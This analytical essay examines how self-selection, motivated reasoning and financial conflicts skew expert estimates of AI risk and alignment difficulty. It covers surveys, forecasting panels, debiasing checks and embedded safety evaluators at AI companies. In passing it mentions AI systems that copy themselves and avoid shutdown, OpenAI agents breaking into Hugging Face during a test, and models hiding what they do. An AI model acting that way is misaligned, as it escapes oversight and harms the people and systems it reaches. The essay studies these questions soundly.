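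In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticized the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required him to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected busy senior people were less likely to respond, and objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

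Dietterich's case is an example of non-response bias, because he stayed out over his opinion of the subject. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace admits that this happens but argues that it can't explain the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and most respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. About 15% of people who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appears on the third.

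A tiny informal poll led Grace to suggest that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, although she doubts the share is that high. In 2023, that would have been about 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them thought the risk was negligible, adding their answers would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which was still 5%.

That calculation assumes that the rest of the non-respondents have views similar to those of respondents. But concerned researchers may be more likely to respond across the whole surveyed population. The odds that a respondent is concerned equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by the ratio of concerned researchers' response rate to that of unconcerned researchers. In the table, "concerned" means giving a probability of at least 10%, as 51% of respondents did in 2024.

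| How many times likelier concerned researchers are to respond | Share of all researchers who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 51% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |

The differences AI Impacts could measure were near the top of this table. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and were more worried than others, so their lower response rate made the results slightly too optimistic. The claim that a sizeable minority of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more would hold even if the sample were quite biased, but the survey is not strong enough evidence to say that half do.

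AI Impacts has a better check than any of these. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. They probably didn't fill in the survey because they were worried about something they had barely considered.

In the same check, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. If thinking about AI risk made most people much more worried, or if only worried people thought about it, the difference should have been large. It was small, unlike the gap between safety researchers and everyone else in Field's survey. But someone can think a lot about the social effects of AI without studying the arguments about alignment.

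Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please its funders. A poll by the news site Cybernews reached a fairly similar result. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 AI researchers surveyed in October 2026 gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. However, the sample was small, and the poll took place shortly after Coxon's resignation and other alarming news.

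Another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about other things day to day.

Estimates can be very different when people choose to take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to wording, the populations surveyed and more than two years of progress in AI. If worried people had selected themselves into the AI Impacts survey in the same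 way, its median would presumably have been much higher than 5%.

AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who have published less and less at the conferences it uses to find people to survey. This is the survey's most important gap for comparing employers.

### Alignment researchers and company staff

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Most respondents didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, and thought the field was neglecting many plausible approaches.

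This is roughly what one would expect if researchers favour the belief that alignment is hard but that more work would help. They might also answer this way if that belief were true, or if people who thought the problem nearly solved had stopped reading LessWrong. "Not on track" is also ambiguous, since a field can be behind because its problem is hard or because too few people are working on it. AE Studio has a stake in the result because it develops neglected approaches, and it took the result as a reason to pursue more of them.

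Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. Researchers who believe this may keep their own doubts to themselves, which makes the mistake harder to correct. The field could then sound more alarmed in public than its members are in private. AE Studio didn't compare respondents' answers with their public statements, so this is a guess.

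These answers are more than two years old and predate many of the most capable models. They also can't show whether company staff are more optimistic than independent researchers. Respondents named 25 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, an average of at most five respondents per organisation.

Surveys of people who work on AI risk can produce different estimates even when they sample similar populations. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, an older survey, was puzzled that its estimates were higher than those in comparable surveys. The commenter suspected that the survey had either attracted people with high estimates or led respondents to give them, but couldn't say how.

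No newer survey seems to have asked company staff and independent safety researchers the same questions. The closest substitute is the non-profit Palisade Research's 2026 interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

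Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed to be interviewed tended to have something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Nanda told the interviewers that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. This fits the theory that safety staff need to believe their work helps, but an unbiased person with a conscience would say the same.

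### Panels that kept both sides at work

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, kept two opposing groups working on the question for eight weeks. Survey respondents, by contrast, can quit when they lose interest. The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change either side's mind.

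One group had eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The other had eleven experts worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended these worried experts. Both groups read background material, debated in writing and by video, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI between now and 2100.

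| Median answer or amount of work | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
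| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group put the odds of catastrophe at about 333 times the sceptics' figure at the start and about 208 times at the end. Much of this small convergence may have had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

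The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The Forecasting Research Institute counts this as moderate evidence that lack of engagement, which safety researchers often attribute to sceptics, doesn't explain the disagreement. Unlike the listeners who leave early in the drop-out model, these sceptics stayed to the end and remained unpersuaded. If the concerned group is more pessimistic because it knows more, that knowledge must be hard to convey in 80 hours. The sceptics can't claim to have won the argument either, because the concerned group kept most of its pessimism.

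The organisers chose participants who already disagreed strongly, so this was a hard test. Many people who find the arguments convincing would already have joined the concerned side, and a typical undecided researcher might have moved further. The result also can't rule out motivated reasoning, since both groups may have had reputations and friendships that made it awkward to change their views. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they couldn't distinguish this from a wish to fit in.

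The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the disagreement about goals is directly about alignment. Their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close, so much of their disagreement about this century is about timing.

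The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. If people who trust such arguments are also more likely to follow them to the end, the drop-out model predicts that the safety field will contain unusually many such people, whether or not their trust is justified.

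The project followed the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose July 2023 report also found large disagreements between superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a tournament estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century, but doesn't specify which group gave it. That is 25 times the sceptics' final estimate and less than a sixth of the concerned group's. The questions weren't identical, but the comparison illustrates that the later project recruited from the two ends of the range.

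The tournament's report also warns about very small probabilities. According to AI Impacts, one group of respondents gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". An effect that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace points out that nobody else seems to have observed it, and doubts that it would be common. If even a much smaller effect is real, part of the gap between superforecasters and other experts may come from how each group is used to expressing the probability of rare events.

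IDM also describes a more recent panel, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But any event that cost more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the results aren't comparable with estimates of extinction. Anonymity should have reduced the pressure to conform, but the organisers would also have needed signed answers from similar people to measure that pressure.

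### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the longest software task an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Institute wrote elsewhere in 2026 that recent results on such tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

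Superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than experts did, so their low estimates of extinction don't seem to come from expecting AI to stall. The 2023 project supports this, since answering its best short-term question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

According to Portfolio, the median expert on another panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The executives have an obvious interest in promising rapid progress, but if experts keep underestimating it, the executives may know more than the experts do.

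However, how fast AI progresses is a separate question from how hard alignment is. Someone who learns that very capable AI will arrive in five years rather than twenty has good reason to raise her p(doom), because there will be less time for safety work, but she hasn't learned anything about how much work alignment needs. More capable models might be easier to align because they understand instructions better, or harder because they are better at hiding what they are doing. Still, if experts misjudge progress over a few months, that seems a reason to distrust precise estimates of difficulty from both optimists and pessimists.

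### Who is moved by argument

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked what they thought. Afterward, 51% of them reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% reported that it led them to do something new at work.

This looks very different from Field's reading experiment, which found no detectable effect. An interviewer can answer the listener's own objections, which a short text can't do, and Gates's interviewees may also have spent longer on the arguments. But there was no comparison group, and some interviewees may have reported an effect out of politeness. A "lasting effect" also needn't mean more concern, because someone who became surer that the arguments were wrong could have reported one too. Politeness is a less likely explanation for the 15% who did something new at work, although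 this was also self-reported.

These interviews count against the idea that the arguments affect only people who have already chosen to work on AI risk. They also suggest how knowledge and selection can combine. If everyone who did something new at work also reported a change in belief, then fewer than a third of those whose beliefs changed also changed what they did at work. If the safety field recruits mainly from people who act, it will gain the few whom the arguments affected most and miss the larger number who found them interesting but carried on as before. The arguments might have improved the beliefs of both groups, but a survey of safety researchers would include only the first.

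The interviews and the adversarial collaboration are easier to reconcile if arguments mostly persuade people who haven't made up their minds. Gates spoke to AI researchers in general, while the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. Testing this directly would require giving the same arguments to undecided and committed people and following both groups for months.

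### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have asked the same people how hard they think alignment is before and after they joined an AI company or an advocacy group. That comparison would be the most likely to reveal motivated reasoning. The Harvard researchers questioned people before and after an event, but it didn't give them a salary, a reputation or new colleagues, as joining an organization can.

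AI Impacts repeats its questions but sends each round to researchers who have recently published at the conferences it covers. On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Individual researchers may have become more worried, newer authors may have been more worried to begin with, or the drop in the response rate from 15% to 10% may have changed who answered. To tell these explanations apart, AI Impacts would need to match each person's answers across rounds.

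Most surveys have also asked about catastrophe rather than how hard alignment is. None of those described here used a scale like the one in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which would show whether company and independent researchers disagree about the technical problem or only about how governments will behave. None recorded how much money or status each respondent stood to lose by changing their mind, or included people who had studied alignment and then decided to do something else.

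Carlsmith's published estimate is a rare "before" figure, but it covers the risk of catastrophe rather than the difficulty of alignment. A before-and-after comparison would also require asking him the same question again.

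## Checks proposed for biased estimates of difficulty

A researcher who writes down her estimate of how hard alignment is before she takes a job creates a baseline that surveys lack. She can't do this later, because she will then have a stake in the answer.

### Checks for one person

The record should contain her credence that alignment is very hard, her main reasons, and the results that would change her mind and by how much. It is meant to expose motivated reasoning that sets in after she joins. Her views may still drift, but she and her critics will be able to see how far. Memory is a poor substitute for this record. When Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall the odds they had given before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had to events that had since happened.

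Her credence today must also equal the average of the credences she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Say her credence is 50% and she thinks a new model has an 80% chance of passing a safety test. If a pass would lower her credence to 45%, a failure must raise it to 70%, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%. If the model then fails and she moves only to 52%, she is explaining the failure away. She may have a good reason, such as a bug in the test, but she has to give it.

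She can also ask whether she would have accepted a result if it had come out the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 on supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Telling some participants to be as unbiased as possible made little difference. They still preferred the study that agreed with them, and their views became more extreme. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study as harshly or as kindly if it had reached the opposite result, and they showed no significant bias. Dana, who checked only her unwelcome experiments for bugs, would have caught her mistake by asking this.

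The evidence for arguing the opposite case is worse, although the exercise sounds the same. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) summarises how the economists who ran the lawsuit experiment later tried to shrink the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions. When participants wrote an essay making the other side's case as convincingly as they could, their predictions ended up slightly further apart, if anything. When participants instead listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was about $4,700, compared with $21,800 without the exercise, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%.

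Perhaps someone who writes the opponent's essay mostly thinks of replies to it. If the result carries over, Evan, who wants today's alignment methods to succeed, should list ways they could fail rather than write a speech for the pessimists. But the experiments were small, and the students in them had held their positions for less than an hour.

Trying a rival framing tests an earlier choice, which is how to divide up the question. Someone who has multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe can start again from the conditions for survival. If the first method gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 60%, she learns that her original estimate depended heavily on the framing, though not which estimate is right. It would then be more honest to report the range. This check takes only an afternoon, but how much it helps is unknown.

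Calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, has the best evidence of all these checks. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies and found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes) by 6 to 11%. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that playing a single computer game about common biases, including confirmation bias, reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months later.

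A 10% improvement would take a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is useful but modest. All of these tests also had checkable answers. Training should help a researcher forecast her own experiments, but nobody knows yet whether it also improves her estimates of how hard it is to align systems that don't exist.

### Checks for groups

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents choose their tests together, so neither side can pick only convenient evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk that barely changed anyone's estimate, but it produced a list of questions whose answers should change them. In the institute's example of a useful question, a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% names an event that she thinks is 20% likely and that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, she should raise her estimate to 29.7%. At least half of the participants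 in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or better.

The two groups mostly needed different questions answered. The worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power. A study that settled one group's doubts might therefore not change the other's views. Both groups cared whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute can ask again before the questions resolve in 2030. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which is at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for.

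An easier check is whether people can state an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version in 2011. Applied to alignment, an optimist writes the case for pessimism, and real pessimists try to pick his essay out from essays by pessimists. If they do no better than chance, he understands them. This test targets the habit of remembering an opponent's silliest arguments, but the adversarial collaboration suggests it may not bring the two sides closer to agreement.

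A version that takes even less effort is to ask a person to name the best critic of their view, someone they would recommend hearing at length. Anyone can pass by naming a respected critic they have never read. But the question does push people to look beyond the critics they happen to meet. Most of those critics will argue badly against any unfamiliar idea, whether or not it is true, so winning arguments with them is almost no evidence of being right.

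Paying randomly chosen people to hear all the arguments would remove the drop-out filter, because nobody could leave at the first weak step. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls already do something similar with ordinary voters. In the earlier four-step example, 70% of those who hear the last step believe the conclusion, compared with 24% of an audience that has to stay for every step. A random sample of 100 people would easily be large enough to distinguish these two figures, since its margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Paying them $100 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $800,000.

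The organisers would still have to decide who writes the briefing papers, and a skilled presenter might persuade a layperson whether or not the argument is correct. They could draw the sample from machine learning researchers and let each side write its own material. They would also have to invite people without naming the topic, because otherwise some would decline on account of it and the selection effect would return.

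### Prizes for critics

Prizes are meant to produce more written rebuttals. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who study alignment, only four of the 800 unworried people (0.5%) write an essay. If a prize raised that to 5%, there would be 40 sceptical essays, and the best would be about 2.2 standard deviations above a typical essay instead of 1.0. It would then be slightly better than the best of the 20 essays by worried people.

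In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that substantially changed its estimates about AI, including the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. The people who held those estimates would also judge the essays. A sponsor biased against a conclusion will probably find the arguments for it unpersuasive, so the contest could leave the sponsor's bias intact and make it more confident that nobody had a good counterargument.

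One critic of the prize pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned reviews from such experts of its reports on when AI might transform the world. The critic read all three reviews of one report as strongly negative, along with two of the three by academic economists on another. The critic thought experts would be more likely to enter if the Fund explained why these reviews hadn't changed its mind, or gave examples of criticism that had. Otherwise, in the critic's view, experts who considered the whole subject silly would see little point in competing. The reports were about timing and economic growth rather than alignment, but the complaint applies to any prize of this kind.

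FTX collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, and several of the winning essays argued that the danger is lower than worried people think. This suggests that judges can reward work they disagree with, though they can do so without changing their minds. A fairer design would give the entries to randomly chosen readers and pay the writers whose essays changed those readers' views the most.

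### What Karnofsky's disclosure did

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he left for a policy role, he said the new job would give him no authority over grants, which removed one way the conflict could do harm.

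Someone guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do more about his conflict of interest. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not then plan to sell all of her shares. He said this was her decision and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also argued that selling would hardly help, since he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president. He called the conflict significant, said it would persist, and left readers to decide how to weigh it.

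Readers now knew that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest and which way it might bias him. He has said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. This goes against his financial interest, so readers have less reason to discount it. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect, but this is harder to take at face value because he is the one with the conflict. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments by AI companies while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. A critic could say that such commitments suit Anthropic better than a law would.

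Readers couldn't tell from the disclosure how much to discount the claim. In the earlier example of a biased judge, hearing "alignment is easy" should move a listener from 50% to somewhere between 50% and 80%, depending on how often bias flips her verdicts. Knowing that she owns shares doesn't narrow that range much.

Disclosures also go out of date. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, then valued at $60 billion, in January 2025 to work on safety strategy, and that the company had not announced the hire. He now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding what safeguards its models need. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth roughly $20 billion.

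Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if their incentive stayed secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. Volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. They still guessed higher than those who weren't told of the incentive. Perhaps advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning.

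If Karnofsky recuses himself from a decision, his bias can't affect it directly, but the people making it also lose whatever he knows. Divestment, by selling or donating shares, removes the financial interest but leaves the marriage, the job and the friendships, which people inside the companies often consider stronger influences.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders usually see only the safety tests a company chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed that independent experts check developers' claims against private information, as auditors do in other industries. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators work inside their offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a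 few days later that they should have editorial independence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised them "employee-like access".

The first difficulty was payment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies also already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who said that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

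There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. AI evaluators also have no agreed measurement that a second inspector could repeat.

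Some evaluators take no payment from the companies they assess. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says that it does not have employee-like access.

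The dispute over publication lasted longer. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the charity METR had begun work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. The sources for OpenAI's terms are Transluce, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's conditions.

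| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
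| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Several staff for six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

The last restriction could bias the public record even if Transluce is honest. Companies usually have their most capable models in-house before releasing them, so the most alarming results may come from models that Transluce can't write about. A board committee will receive the full report, but readers won't. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can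 at least know that information is missing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations but fell short of what Altman promised.

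Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months is much better than six days.

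Selection effects also apply to evaluators. People who join an organisation that looks for deceptive AI probably worried about it beforehand, so they may correct a company's optimism but introduce some of the safety field's pessimism. Including a sceptic in each team would be an easy remedy. But even a balanced team would mostly learn about present models. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. They are probably even less informative about systems far more capable than today's.

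### Correcting ten experts by hand

Most readers have to work with published opinions. A reader might hear that ten alignment researchers put the chance that alignment is very hard at about 40% on average, and suspect that only people who were already worried joined the field. He could then use the figures from the earlier example of self-selection, in which the source population averages 10%, people below 20% stay out, and those who join average 39% on their first day. With these figures, selection adds 1.76 in log-odds.

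The reader wants to know what ten people drawn at random from that population would say after doing the same work. If the researchers have learned nothing relevant since they joined, he should subtract the whole 1.76 from the log-odds of 40%, which are −0.41. That leaves about −2.16, or 10%, and means he has learned nothing new from the ten.

But perhaps they joined with only a rough impression, and years of work have replaced nine-tenths of it. Then only a tenth of the filter's effect survives in what they say today. He should subtract 0.18, which leaves about −0.58, or 36%. The general formula is

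corrected log-odds = reported log-odds − (1 − w) × b

where b is the amount the filter added and w is the share of the first impression that later work has replaced. The table also varies how widely people in the original population disagreed, because a wider spread makes the filter stronger.

| Share of the first impression replaced, w | Narrow spread (σ = 1, b = 1.38) | Medium spread (σ = 1.5, b = 1.76) | Wide spread (σ = 2, b = 2.15) |
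|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Half | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Nine-tenths | 37% | 36% | 35% |

The reader's answer depends far more on how much the researchers learned than on how strong the filter was. Asking more researchers wouldn't help much either, because even with only ten, chance would typically move the average by about 6 percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between 10% and 36%.

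A researcher who skimmed the arguments at first and has now worked through them properly can replace her first impression. But new experimental evidence whose strength everyone agrees on leaves the gap between worried and unworried people unchanged, so the reader would still have to subtract the full 1.76. Ten years of study is therefore a reason to trust the ten only if it could have overturned their initial beliefs.

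A reader could estimate w if the researchers had written down their views when they joined. If two researchers started at 25% and 75%, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds, and now say 30% and 56%, the gap has halved, which suggests that their first impressions have lost about half their influence. Colleagues who copy each other would also converge, so it would be better to compare people who work in different places. Without such records, an unfiltered group might say anything from 10% to 36%, and the reader's own views about safety research will probably decide which end of that range he finds more plausible.

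### How the checks can go wrong

People are quick to apply these checks to their opponents. In one of the lawsuit experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein's team explained the bias to participants before they made their predictions. Participants' own predictions were no less biased, but they became more likely to expect bias from the other side. A reader who has just learned about motivated reasoning may likewise expect it from AI companies or doomsayers, whichever he already distrusted.

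Discounting the evidence on only one side quickly produces false confidence. If one expert says "easy" and an equally good one says "hard", each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the verdicts cancel out. A reader who starts at even odds and cuts only the "hard" ratio to 1.5 ends up 73% sure that alignment is easy. With three independent experts on each side, he would be 95% sure, although the evidence is still balanced. He can guard against this by choosing the size of the discount before he knows which conclusion it will affect.

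It is also easy to correct for the same bias twice. Suppose half the effect of the ten researchers' first impressions remains, and the reader has rightly lowered their 40% to 22%. He then makes a second deduction of the same size because their careers depend on the problem, which takes him to 10%. The second deduction is justified only if their careers raised their estimates by a separate amount. If they already held these views when they joined the field, he has corrected for the same bias twice. This can also happen when a researcher who knows she tends towards alarm lowers her own figure before publishing it, and readers who know her reputation lower it again. Experts could help by stating which corrections they have made, for instance by giving one figure for their own view and another that takes everyone else's into account.

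Discussing motives can also distract from the arguments. A reader could have followed the whole dispute over MIRI's and Mechanize's money without learning whether success with weak models is evidence about strong ones. Motives are an attractive subject because discussing them requires no knowledge of machine learning. A sensible order is to examine the argument first, note which steps one can't judge, and then consider the author's incentives only for those steps.
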